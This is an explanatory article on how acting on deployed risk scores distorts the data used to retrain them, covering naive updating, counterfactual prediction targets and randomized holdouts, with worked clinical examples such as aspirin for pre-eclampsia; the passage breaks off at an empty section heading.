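# Training Deployed Predictors on Outcomes Their Predictions Did Not Influence: Randomized Holdouts and Counterfactual Targets

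## How acting on a prediction changes the data it learns from

A risk score is a number, usually an estimated probability, that a statistical model assigns to a single case, such as the chance that a patient will have a heart attack, a borrower will default, or a child will come to harm at home. Organisations use these scores to decide how to act. Doctors treat patients with high scores, lenders turn applicants away, and child welfare agencies open investigations. Those actions change what happens to people, and the organisation trains the next version of the model on records of these outcomes. The new version therefore fits a mixture of people's initial risk and the effect of the old score on how others dealt with them.

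One solution is to train on a counterfactual outcome, which is the outcome a case would have had if the decision had been different or no prediction had been made. An example is whether a patient who took a drug would have had a heart attack without it. Nobody can observe this for an individual, so researchers estimate it for groups, using people whose scores they withhold at random or past records that they reweight. A proposal for AI question-answering systems instead uses occasions when a random event hides the system's answer from everyone.

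### From score to treatment to retraining

Pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, endangers both mother and fetus. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to give it only to women who are likely enough to need it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) uses the ASPRE score, which estimates a woman's risk from an early scan, as its running example. Suppose a hospital adopts the score and women with high scores take aspirin, which prevents pre-eclampsia in some of them. A few years later, the population has changed and the hospital refits the score to recent pregnancies. The new data include many women whose scans looked dangerous but whose pregnancies went well. A model fitted to these data gives such scans a lower risk, and doctors who rely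 on it prescribe less aspirin to the women who most need it.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use the term "naive updating" for retraining on observed outcomes as if earlier scores had not influenced them. They compare it to misjudging influenza after widespread vaccination. Vaccination makes influenza look like a minor threat, and someone who read only the new figures might conclude that vaccination had become unnecessary.

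A few symbols make the mechanism exact. X stands for the features on record before the decision, such as the scan measurements. T is the decision, 1 if the doctor treats and 0 if not. Y is the outcome that follows, 1 for the event everyone hopes to avoid. Each person has two possible outcomes, Y0 without treatment and Y1 with it; the record shows Y0 for untreated people and Y1 for treated people, never both. The propensity, e(x), is the probability that a person with features x receives treatment. If treatment is unrelated to Y0 and Y1 among people with the same features, then

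P(Y = 1 | X = x) = (1 − e(x)) · P(Y0 = 1 | X = x) + e(x) · P(Y1 = 1 | X = x).

Ordinary training estimates the observed rate on the left-hand side. The two risks on the right depend on the patient and the drug, while e(x) depends on what doctors do. Once doctors consult a score, e(x) changes with the score, and the observed rate can change substantially even if both risks stay the same. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) therefore treats deploying a predictor as a causal intervention, with the prediction as one of the causes of the outcome.

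Acting on a prediction can alter outcomes or leave them unobserved, and the two problems need separate handling. The pre-eclampsia file contains altered outcomes. A woman took aspirin and stayed well, so her record shows Y = 0, but that is her outcome with treatment (Y1), and her outcome without it (Y0) might have been 1. The entry looks normal, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that the file may not even show that anyone intervened. A lender's file has unobserved outcomes, a problem known as selective labels. An applicant who got no loan has no repayment history, so the file at least shows that the outcome is missing.

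Deleting everyone who received treatment does not by itself repair the data, because it replaces altered outcomes with missing ones. Doctors had reasons for leaving the remaining patients untreated, and some of those reasons may not appear in the record. If doctors treated every patient above some score, no untreated patients with high scores remain to learn from. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against updating a model on people who received a score but no treatment.

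### A patient whose risk never changes

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient with a 50% risk of the event if untreated and a 10% risk if treated. Suppose that nobody treated such patients before the score existed, so that the first model correctly gives them 50%. Suppose also that doctors then treat each of them with probability equal to the score. With a score s, the rate in the next batch of records is

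h(s) = 0.5 · (1 − s) + 0.1 · s = 0.5 − 0.4s,

and under naive updating this rate becomes the next score. For 1,000 such patients in each round, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Round | Score in use | Treated | Events among treated | Events among untreated | Observed rate (next score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 50 | 250 | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 300 | 30 | 350 | 38% |
| 3 | 38% | 380 | 38 | 310 | 34.8% |
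| 4 | 34.8% | 348 | 35 | 326 | 36.1% |
| Limit | 35.7% | 357 | 36 | 321 | 35.7% |

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by −0.4, which is why the scores land alternately below and above it. The limit solves s = 0.5 − 0.4s, so s = 0.5/1.4, or about 35.7%. (Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention 30% as an example of a stable score for this patient; the exact value depends on how treatment follows from the score.)

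A score of 35.7% passes the usual calibration check because 35.7% of the patients who receive it go on to have the event, so further retraining does not change it. The score is an average of the risks with and without treatment, weighted by the treatment rate that the score itself produces. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will considerably underestimate that risk, which is actually 50%. If the local rule is to treat above 40%, the doctor will leave the patient untreated. Even if treatment continues to follow the score as before, the stable score leads to 143 fewer treatments and 57 more events per thousand patients than the original score.

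Naive updating also misranks patients, because it lowers their scores in proportion to how well treatment works on them. A second patient might have a 40% risk with or without treatment. His score is 40% in every round, so the stable model ranks him above the first patient, even though her untreated risk is higher and only she would benefit from treatment.

The first row of the table also shows what leads hospitals to retrain their models. The model predicted 50% and the records show 30%, so anyone who monitors its accuracy will find that it overestimates risk by 20 points. The records would show 45% if the treatment had cut the risk only to 40%, and 25% if it had removed the risk entirely, which would make the model look even worse. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, make the general point that the better a model and the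 interventions it prompts work, the sooner the model will seem to decay. They doubt that refitting is always the right response, and recommend modelling the interventions together with the outcome.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that forecasts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond to the forecast with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the fall, so the forecast is recorded as a false alarm. The hospital might then abandon the model even though it was helping clinicians protect patients.

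### What naive updating does in theory and in simulation

Liley and colleagues study the loop in a more general form. Their model divides a patient's features into those nobody can change, such as age, those a doctor can change, such as current medication, and those missing from the record. A higher score leads to a larger intervention, which lowers the risk. Each period brings new patients from the same population, and analysts fit each new score only to data from the latest period. The model assumes that each score exactly equals the observed risk, with no sampling error, so more data would not improve the fit.

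Under these assumptions, each score is a decreasing function h of the one before, and a decreasing function has exactly one point where input and output agree. If the slope of h at that point is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle (unless they start exactly there) and end up swinging between two values. They converge if interventions respond weakly enough to the score and risk responds weakly enough to interventions. For the patient above, the slope was −0.4 and the scores converged. If doctors instead treat everyone above 40% and no one below, a score of 50% leads to universal treatment and an observed rate of 10%, while a score of 10% leads to no treatment and an observed rate of 50%. The scores alternate between these two values for as long as the hospital keeps retraining. The theorem assumes smooth responses, so it does not cover a cut-off, but the swing is of the same kind.

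Liley and colleagues also simulate a case in which a better model looks worse. The old model crudely sorts patients into two risk levels, while its replacement is a logistic regression with the correct form for the true risk. When both are trained on 100 patients with no interventions in place, the old model misses the true risk by 0.124 on average and the new one by 0.056. When the old model's scores drive interventions before the new model's training data are collected, the new model's error is 0.197, even when measured against the risks after those interventions. Someone comparing 0.124 with 0.197 would keep the old model. This single constructed example shows that the reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

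In the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) illustrate the size of this effect with a simulation using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. For the retraining experiment, they split intensive-care admissions into ten successive periods, trained a mortality model on one period, and simulated deploying it in the next by changing some recorded deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model and repeated the process. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, and only 5% of correct warnings leading to a saved life, specificity (the share of survivors correctly left unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the arithmetic above implies.

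That drop probably overstates the usual damage. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings saved a life, and to 0.41 when half did. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to survive, which may explain some of the decline. Deleting the patients on whom staff had acted, or adding a feature that marked them, did not fully restore performance.

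Vaid and colleagues also found that a hospital acting on one model's predictions can spoil the data for another model it has not yet built. They simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which often precedes death, and then trained a mortality model for the first time on the resulting records, so no retraining was involved. The mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when 5% of the kidney warnings worked, and to 0.54 when half did.

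Rationing a treatment by prognosis makes the predicted outcome more likely, whereas the interventions described so far made it less likely. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, under a rule that denies it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a transplant patient with severe lung failure. She does not receive ECMO and dies, as do others like her, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Later improvements in ECMO cannot show up in the data, because none of these patients receive it.

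van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that standard accuracy checks can miss this. In their hypothetical case a cancer centre reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients with the longest expected survival, which means those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the policy takes treatment away from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model separates short survivors from long ones at least as well as before. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing about outcomes. The patient with the 50% risk fits the pattern.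 Her first score was calibrated before deployment and her stable score after it, and no single score could be both unless acting on it made no difference to her.

### Performative prediction and the trouble with stable scores

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave the general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the distribution of the data it is meant to predict. Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on model θ. Repeated risk minimization deploys a model, collects data from D(θ), picks the model with the lowest average error on those data, and repeats the process with that model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization when the analyst takes the model's influence into account, and "naive updating" when the analyst does not. A model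 is performatively stable if it has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own deployment produced. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Stability is a weak guarantee. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated to the outcomes it brings about, even within every group defined by the features and the prediction, and still have the highest possible performative error. Liley and colleagues judge risk scores by the results of the interventions they guide. In a counterexample with two equally common kinds of patient, the average risk is 0.5 without intervention and 0.428 under the stable score. Another score, which directs all intervention to the high-risk patients, lowers it to 0.423 at the same cost. The gain is small,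 but it shows that convergence does not always find the best use of a budget.

Performative optimality would not help the patient in the table either. Under squared error, the best score for her, given the treatment that follows from it, is 38.9%, with an average error of 0.228, compared with 0.230 at the stable score of 35.7%. Both scores are far from 50% because they are chosen only to predict well, without regard to her health.

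For some purposes, a stable score is appropriate. A hospital predicting how many beds it will need should count the effect of its own treatments. Liley and colleagues accept naive updating where accuracy is the only concern, or where a score informs patients without guiding what anyone does, and they add that people trust a model more readily when its scores are stable. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know what will happen if she does nothing. Liley and colleagues point out that once every patient receives a score, even the outcomes that would have occurred without the score become counterfactual. Nobody can observe those outcomes unless the hospital withholds the score from some patients.

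## Which counterfactual outcome to predict

Doctors can still treat a patient when the hospital withholds her risk score. For example, they can follow guidelines on aspirin in pregnancy, which exist independently of the ASPRE score. The phrase "had nobody acted on the prediction" can therefore mean that the patient goes without treatment, or that she receives whatever care her doctors would have chosen without the score.

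Take again the patient whose risk is 50% if untreated and 10% if treated. The earlier example assumed that nobody treated such patients before the score existed. Suppose instead that doctors treat 25% of them when they don't see the score and 75% when they do, and that within this group the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to risk. The risk is then 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40% with the score withheld, and 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20% with the score in use.

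| Risk | This patient | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 50% | What happens if she does not take the drug? |
| With treatment | 10% | What happens if she takes it? |
| Usual care, score withheld | 40% | What happens if her doctors decide without the score? |
| Score in use | 20% | How many such patients will have the event under the present system? |

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs both the 50% and the 10%. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) defines the target for such decisions as E[Y0|X], the average outcome among people with features X under a fixed baseline decision. For a yes-or-no outcome, this average is a probability. The baseline is usually not to intervene, such as not investigating a call to a child welfare hotline. Estimating E[Y0|X] from ordinary records requires assumptions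 about how people made the past decisions.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues aim to predict the 40%, the risk under standard practice, so that a doctor who sees a high number can go beyond standard practice. This target also suits a manager deciding whether to keep the score, because the gap between 40% and 20% is the score's effect. But a doctor who mistakes 40% for the risk without the drug will underestimate that risk by 10 points. The two targets are the same only if nobody would treat such patients without the score, or if treatment makes no difference.

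van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe a case in which confusing them could have cost lives. A model estimated the risk of death among hospital patients with pneumonia, and the plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had often given them intensive care, which worked. Sending them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low. No earlier score had to distort the records for this to happen, since ordinary medical practice was enough.

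For an AI system that answers questions, the corresponding target is what would happen if nobody read the answer. Like the 40%, it includes whatever people would have done anyway, so it can help someone decide whether to do more.

### Untreated for how long

The prediction target must also specify how long the baseline decision lasts, because a patient who goes without a drug today may start it next year. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) defines a patient's risk in four ways when treatment may begin after the prediction. The paper illustrates these definitions with data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The ten-year figures for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, are as follows.

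| Definition | Estimate | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% | Deciding on the treatment |
| Death under recent transplant practice | 43% | Telling the patient what to expect if practice stays the same |
| Death before a transplant | 34% | Describing the danger of the waiting list |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% | Planning dialysis services, since 5% remain alive and on dialysis |

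All four numbers could appear on a website as "your risk". But van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the definition that removes treatment can inform the decision to start it, because the other three assume that new patients will receive treatment as often as past patients did. A figure like the 34% may be low for a group because its members get transplants quickly and have little time to die while waiting. An official who moved the group down the list because of that low figure would raise the risk that the figure was supposed to measure.

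Four estimation methods produced the range of 59–62%. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because all four depend on the records containing every factor that influenced both transplantation and survival. The analysis used age, type of dialysis and, in two of the methods, three other health measures.

*Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses people who start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, helps doctors decide whether to prescribe statins. Its developers used data from people who were not taking statins at the outset, but ignored any statins those people started later. So someone can have a low score because similar people in the data went on to take statins.

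Adding treatment to the model as a feature and setting it to "no" is not enough to predict the outcome without treatment. In a cardiovascular model built on more than 400,000 New Zealanders, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues enter the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, and obtain a five-year risk of 11%. If they change only the medication entry to "no", the risk drops to 8%. Stopping the medication is unlikely to protect her. The predicted risk probably drops because the model omits past high blood pressure, which led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk of disease.

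### The riskiest patients and those who gain most

Even a correct estimate of untreated risk does not show how much treatment would help a patient. Suppose a drug lowers the risk from 50% to 10% for one kind of patient and from 70% to 65% for another. A hospital has 100 patients of each kind and enough of the drug for 100 people. Treating the patients with the higher untreated risk prevents 5 events, while treating the other group prevents 40. To rank patients by benefit, the hospital needs the difference between the two risks, so it has to estimate the outcome with treatment as well as without it.

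The rankings by risk and by benefit agree when treatment removes the same proportion of everyone's risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia to about 63% of its untreated level. On that assumption, aspirin lowers a 10% risk by 3.7 percentage points and a 1% risk by 0.37, so it is safe to use the score to decide who comes first. Measuring the score's accuracy cannot show whether the proportion is constant, because that depends on aspirin's effect.

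For some services, predicted risk has been a poor guide to benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses an American programme that scored unemployment benefit claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need the benefit. Those with high scores had to attend employment and training services. The scores predicted duration better than earlier models had, but a 2003 study by Black and colleagues found that predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Predicting duration more accurately would therefore not have directed the services to the people who could benefit from them.

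Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined how baseline risk related to benefit in five randomized trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but their benefits varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Targeting by estimated benefit did substantially better than targeting by risk when the estimates were accurate, and this remained true when the estimates were somewhat biased or the policymaker gave extra weight to people at high risk.

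However, Sharma and Wilder obtained accurate estimates by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, which no agency can do. The features and data in most of the trials were not enough to predict individual benefit well. Their result therefore shows the gain that better data could bring, but an agency with ordinary records has little reason to expect it. Untreated risk is easier to estimate than benefit because it requires predicting only the outcome without treatment, not the outcome with treatment as well.

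An agency may also have a duty to attend to the riskiest cases. Child welfare services must respond whenever there is significant suspicion that a child is in danger, so Coston and colleagues design their evaluation for a system meant to identify the highest-risk cases. Liu and colleagues accept that helping the neediest first can be right even if it produces less total benefit, but they want agencies to state and defend that choice.

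The argument from need is weaker when the intervention is also a burden. Cook County, Illinois, for a time used a chart that recommended supervision, in the form of electronic monitoring, for defendants awaiting trial if their predicted risk of missing court or committing a new crime was high. Liu and colleagues estimate that monitoring reduced missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants, but that the effect differed considerably by race and was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants. They do not consider the analysis strong enough to settle policy. They argue that officials who want to watch high-risk people more closely need a moral reason, and cannot simply assume that monitoring works best on them.

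### When usual care changes

Usual care is an unstable reference point because staff learn from the tools they use. After some years with a score, doctors may know which scans it rates as dangerous and treat those patients even when they cannot see the score. If this raises the treatment rate among patients without scores from 25% to 50%, the patient's risk under usual care falls from 40% to 30%, although neither she nor the drug has changed. If it raises the rate to 75%, patients without scores have the same 20% risk as patients with scores, and a model trained on them would predict the same 20% that naive updating produces.

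Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not regard this as a serious problem. They treat a lasting change in doctors' behaviour as another form of population drift, which the next model should reflect. They also suggest assigning some staff only to patients without scores, which assumes that what staff learned from the score in one period does not last into the next.

Their answer works if the hospital wants to know what the score adds to current practice, which may be very little once doctors have learned from it. The answer does not help a doctor who reads the score as the patient's risk without treatment, which is still 50%. If she decides not to treat because the new score is 20%, she repeats the mistake that the hospital withheld scores to avoid.

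E[Y0|X] does not change when doctors merely become more willing to prescribe. Liu and colleagues prefer such targets to ordinary risk predictions partly for this reason, since past records often mix periods with different policies. They mention "zombie predictions", a term Koepke and Robinson introduced in 2018 for scores that overestimate risk because their training data predate reforms that lowered it. Even with the baseline fixed at "no aspirin", the target can drift, because pregnant women receive other care, and improvements in that care can change their risk.

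### Checking a number that should not come true

Once the model is in use, the patient's correct score of 50% will seem too high, as the first model's did, because only 20% of patients like her will have the event. Coston and colleagues warn that testing against observed outcomes makes a valid counterfactual model look less accurate in exactly the cases where treatment works. Testing only on untreated patients can also mislead, as can training only on them.

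Someone could also defend an inaccurate score this way. If a score predicts a 50% risk and the observed rate is 20%, the data fit an untreated risk of 50% with an effective drug just as well as an untreated risk of 20% with a drug that does nothing. In the second case, the score is 30 points too high. Anyone who defends the score by saying that treatment lowered the rate therefore needs separate evidence that it did.

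Withholding the score for some patients supplies part of that evidence, but 25% of them still receive the drug, so their event rate is 40% rather than the untreated rate of 50%. The hospital also needs to know how many patients in each group received the drug. In the example, showing doctors the score leads to 50 more treatments and 20 fewer events per hundred patients. If the score affects outcomes only through the drug, and the drug lowers risk equally for whichever of these patients doctors choose to treat, each treatment lowers risk by 20/50, or 40 percentage points. Without any treatment, the event rate in the group without scores would then be 40% + 0.25 × 40 points = 50%. If either assumption fails, this calculation can give the wrong answer.

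Because such assumptions are hard to test, some statisticians prefer to predict only what will actually happen, not hypothetical risks. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues reply that the intended use should determine the target, and they recommend checking how much the predictions change under different assumptions. They concede that validating an estimate of untreated risk may require the same assumptions as making it. The objection is a good reason to report how uncertain such estimates are, but it does not make the 20% more useful to a doctor choosing a treatment.

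### Judging the score as an intervention

Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a score into an institution is a policy intervention and should be judged by its effects on decisions and outcomes. Even an accurate score changes nothing if staff ignore it. In one large pilot, researchers randomized which caseworkers could see a tool that recommended a job programme for each client based on the programme's estimated effect. The caseworkers largely disregarded the tool, even though it predicted benefit and not just risk. But a weak predictor might improve outcomes by making decisions more consistent or subjecting them to more oversight.

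Another counterfactual is what the institution would do with no model at all, which Johnson and Zhang (2022) call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". For a housing agency, the alternative may be a list of priority categories that reflects local ties, health needs and old ideas about who deserves help. For a court, it is the judge's discretion. A score may improve on these alternatives despite obvious faults, or fail to improve on them despite being accurate.

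A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, made this comparison for a pretrial risk score. Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, staff calculated the score for every case, but judges saw it only in randomly selected cases. Liu and colleagues report that showing the score had a negligible effect on judges' decisions overall, and that there were few notable differences in what defendants went on to do. A test of predictive accuracy could not have measured these effects. The result comes from one county, and the trial may have understated the effect because judges could apply what they learned from the score to cases where they didn't see it.

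A counterfactual target addresses only part of this critique. The 50% and 10% are this patient's predicted risks under each option, so they correct the error that naive updating introduces. But the hospital cannot tell from them whether doctors will act on the score. If doctors treat 25% of such patients with or without it, her risk is 40% either way and the hospital has paid for a tool that has no effect. The hospital also cannot tell whether the money would have done more good buying extra treatment, which Liu and colleagues suggest is often the better choice where treatment is very scarce.

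However, the critique also depends on a counterfactual, because measuring the effect of introducing a score requires knowing what would have happened without it, which is the 40% in the example. A hospital that withholds the score from randomly chosen patients can use their records both to estimate this figure and to train its next model.

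## Withholding the score from a random group

Suppose a hospital refits the ASPRE score every five years. Some months before each refit, it starts randomly assigning each woman who comes in for her early scan to be scored or held out. Most women get a score as usual. Nobody calculates a score for the held-out women, whose doctors decide whether to prescribe aspirin using guidelines and their own judgement. Once the held-out women's pregnancies have ended, analysts fit the new score to those women's records alone. The hospital then uses the new score until the next refit.

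Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who work out this procedure in detail, hold people out only at the end of each period, so that the training data are as recent as possible when the new score replaces the old one.

### What the lottery has to guarantee

Patients must be randomly selected for the holdout before anyone sees their scores. Otherwise, a doctor might remove patients with alarming scores, leaving the holdout healthier than the population the new score is for. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that volunteers may also be unrepresentative, and that a score trained on them could then be inaccurate and harm patients in general. A hospital can balance its volunteers on some recorded characteristics, but only random selection also balances the unrecorded ones on average.

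The hospital could calculate scores for the held-out women but hide them, as the courts did in the Dane County trial. Analysts can then check the old score against outcomes it could not have influenced, as long as someone makes sure the scores stay hidden.

Doctors can still prescribe aspirin to held-out women, so the new score estimates risk under usual care, which was 40% for the patient in the earlier example. Companies often withhold the action itself rather than the score. *Causality in machine learning*, a post by Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, describes a mobile phone carrier that predicts which customers are about to leave and offers them a special deal. To find out who would have stayed anyway, the carrier can pick some of these customers at random and make them no offer. This "holdback" group shows the outcome without the deal, but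 only for the kind of customer the model already selects. A group drawn at random from all customers would also include the kinds of customer the model wrongly rates as loyal.

### Patients who were scored but left untreated

Every hospital already has records of women who received a score and took no aspirin. These records cannot replace a lottery for estimating the risk under usual care, because usual care includes aspirin for some patients.

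An analyst could try to use the treated women as well. She asks doctors how often they would treat such a patient if they had no score, and then uses their answer to weight the event rates in the existing records:

P(Y = 1 | x, no score) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | x, T = a) · P(T = a | x, no score).

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that this method usually fails. If doctors follow the score closely, everyone with features x gets the same decision, so one of the two event rates is missing. Even when both rates are available, the score may have changed which women with features x the doctors treat.

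The earlier example assumed that doctors' choice of whom to treat among similar patients was unrelated to risk. Suppose instead that half of these patients have a family history that doctors hear about but do not record. Patients with the history have a 70% risk if untreated and 14% if treated, while the rest have a 30% risk if untreated and 6% if treated. The average risks are still 50% untreated and 10% treated. Doctors still treat 25% of these patients when they don't see the score and 75% when they do, starting with those who have the history.

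| Per 100 such patients | Score withheld | Score in use |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, with family history | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Treated, without family history | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Event rate among the untreated | 43.3% | 30% |
| Event rate among the treated | 14% | 11.3% |
| Event rate overall | 36% | 16% |

The analyst has only the right-hand column and the doctors' report that they would treat 25%. She estimates the risk under usual care as 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 11.3%, or about 25%, but the actual risk is 36%. From the untreated women alone, she would estimate the risk without treatment as 30%, also far below the actual 50%. In a holdout, the doctors choose whom to treat as they would without a score, so she can get the 36% directly from the records, even though nobody recorded the family history.

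Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues allow one substitute for random assignment. If some doctors never adopted the score, their patients can serve as a holdout, provided that the patients and the doctors' habits are typical. That condition is hard to check, since doctors who reject a new tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

### When staff remember the score

Randomizing individual patients gives each doctor some patients with scores and some without, so what she learns from the scores can change how she treats the patients without them. The previous section described how this contamination distorts the next model.

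The usual remedy is cluster assignment, in which the hospital randomly selects doctors or clinics and withholds scores for all their patients. This reduces contamination because staff in the holdout are not reading scores for other patients at the same time. However, it also reduces the information in the sample, since patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. By a standard formula, m patients from one clinic, with a correlation of r between their outcomes, carry as much information about the average event rate as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent patients. With 20 clinics, 100 patients in each and a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 patients are equivalent to about 336 independent ones. The loss is usually smaller for a model that mainly compares patients within the same clinic.

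Cluster assignment does not help if the chosen clinics used the score until last month. Holding out the same clinics every time would avoid this problem, but their patients would never benefit from the score, and the clinics might become atypical over the years.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also suggest giving held-out patients a score based on expert opinion, without telling staff which kind of score each patient has. This suits settings where patients do about as well with an expert score as with none. Staff then cannot treat the two groups differently based on the kind of score, but the held-out patients' outcomes reflect care in which doctors consult an expert score, which may differ from usual care.

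A hospital can look for contamination by comparing the treatment rate in the holdout with the rate before it introduced the score. A rise from 25% to 50% would be a warning, but a new guideline could cause the same rise.

### How the cost grows with the population

People in the holdout go without a useful score, so the procedure has a cost. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare it with the cost of never updating and of naive updating. Let N be the number of people who arrive per year, δ the time between updates in years, and n the number held out before each update. Let f be a person's risk under usual care and g the risk with the score in use. The cost of a policy is the number of events that it fails to prevent but a perfectly accurate score would have prevented. On average this is k₁ for each held-out person, while for everyone else it is k₂ times the squared error of the score as an estimate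 of f. Leaving out a term that can be kept smaller than the others, the yearly cost of a holdout is at most about

k₁ · n/δ + k₂ · N · (A/n + B · δ).

The first term is the loss from withholding scores. A/n is the error from training on only n people, and B · δ is the error that builds up as the population changes between updates. A larger holdout reduces the training error but increases the loss from withholding scores. More frequent updates reduce the error from population change, but they also increase that loss if each update needs its own holdout. If n grows as N^(1/3) and δ shrinks as 1/N^(1/3), all three terms grow as N^(2/3). When the population is eight times as large, the total is then only four times as large, so the total per person halves.

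With a million arrivals a year, and ignoring constants, this would mean 100 updates a year with 100 people held out before each. Few hospitals could refit a score that often. If the hospital keeps to its five-year schedule, B · δ does not shrink, and the cost of the holdout also grows in proportion to N, so the N^(2/3) result does not apply to the ASPRE example as described.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare a holdout on a fixed update schedule with an ideal hospital that updates on the same schedule but can observe outcomes under usual care without withholding any scores. They prove that if updates are frequent enough and the holdout size n grows as the square root of the population size N, the loss with a holdout approaches that of the ideal hospital as N grows. The loss from never updating or from naive updating remains higher by some factor, however large the population.

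If the score is never updated, the total cost grows at least in proportion to N, the number of people. This is because the old score becomes less accurate as the population changes, and the resulting error adds a cost per person that does not depend on N.

For naive updating, the proof follows two successive scores. Let Δ be the squared error of the earlier one. It costs k₂Δ per person, so it lowers the average event rate by k₁ − k₂Δ compared with usual care. Analysts then fit the later score to these lowered rates. It underestimates f by about k₁ − k₂Δ on average, and its squared error is at least the square of that gap. Ignoring drift within the two periods, the combined cost per person is therefore at least

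k₂Δ + k₂(k₁ − k₂Δ)².

The loss over a pair of periods cannot be zero. If the earlier score is perfect (Δ = 0), it prevents many events, which gives the later score a large error. The later score avoids that error only if the earlier one was useless. Each pair of periods therefore adds some minimum loss per person, and the total loss grows at least in proportion to N.

### What the theorems assume

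The theorems require the population to change enough to make updating worthwhile, but slowly enough that a recently fitted score is still roughly right. After a sudden shock no existing score is reliable, although a new holdout would let the hospital fit another. The theorems also assume that the training error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the model has the wrong form, some error remains however many people the hospital holds out, and the cost of the holdout grows in proportion to N even if the hospital updates the score more and more often. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the holdout to stay closer to the ideal than the other policies do.

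The most doubtful assumption is that more accurate scores prevent more events. This is false for the patient with a 50% untreated risk if nobody would treat her without a score and doctors treat patients like her in proportion to their score. An accurate score of 50% leads to an event rate of 30%, while an inaccurate score of 100% leads doctors to treat everyone like her and lowers the rate to 10%. An accurate score is best only if overtreatment also counts as a harm, for example because of side effects, but these theorems count only the predicted event. A limit on the number of treatments would also penalise exaggerated scores, but then only the ranking of patients matters, so a score that is too low for everyone by the same proportion does no harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the result on never updating and naive updating needs only a looser relation between a score's error and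 the number of events, but this looser assumption still implies that a perfectly accurate score leads to the fewest events.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulated population of 200,000 followed over 50 time points, updating the score after every ten. The score uses 22 features similar to those of ASPRE, and the true risk also depends on a feature that the score lacks. At each time point, the 10% of people with the highest scores receive an intervention that lowers their risk factors, including the hidden one. The cost of never updating rises as the population drifts, and the cost of naive updating rises dramatically. With a holdout of either of the two sizes tested, the cost stays low except for a spike at the end of each period, when some people go without scores. The simulation was built to satisfy the paper's assumptions, including the looser version of the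 one about usefulness, so it illustrates the theorems but is not independent evidence that hospitals behave this way.

### Whether any alternative can compete

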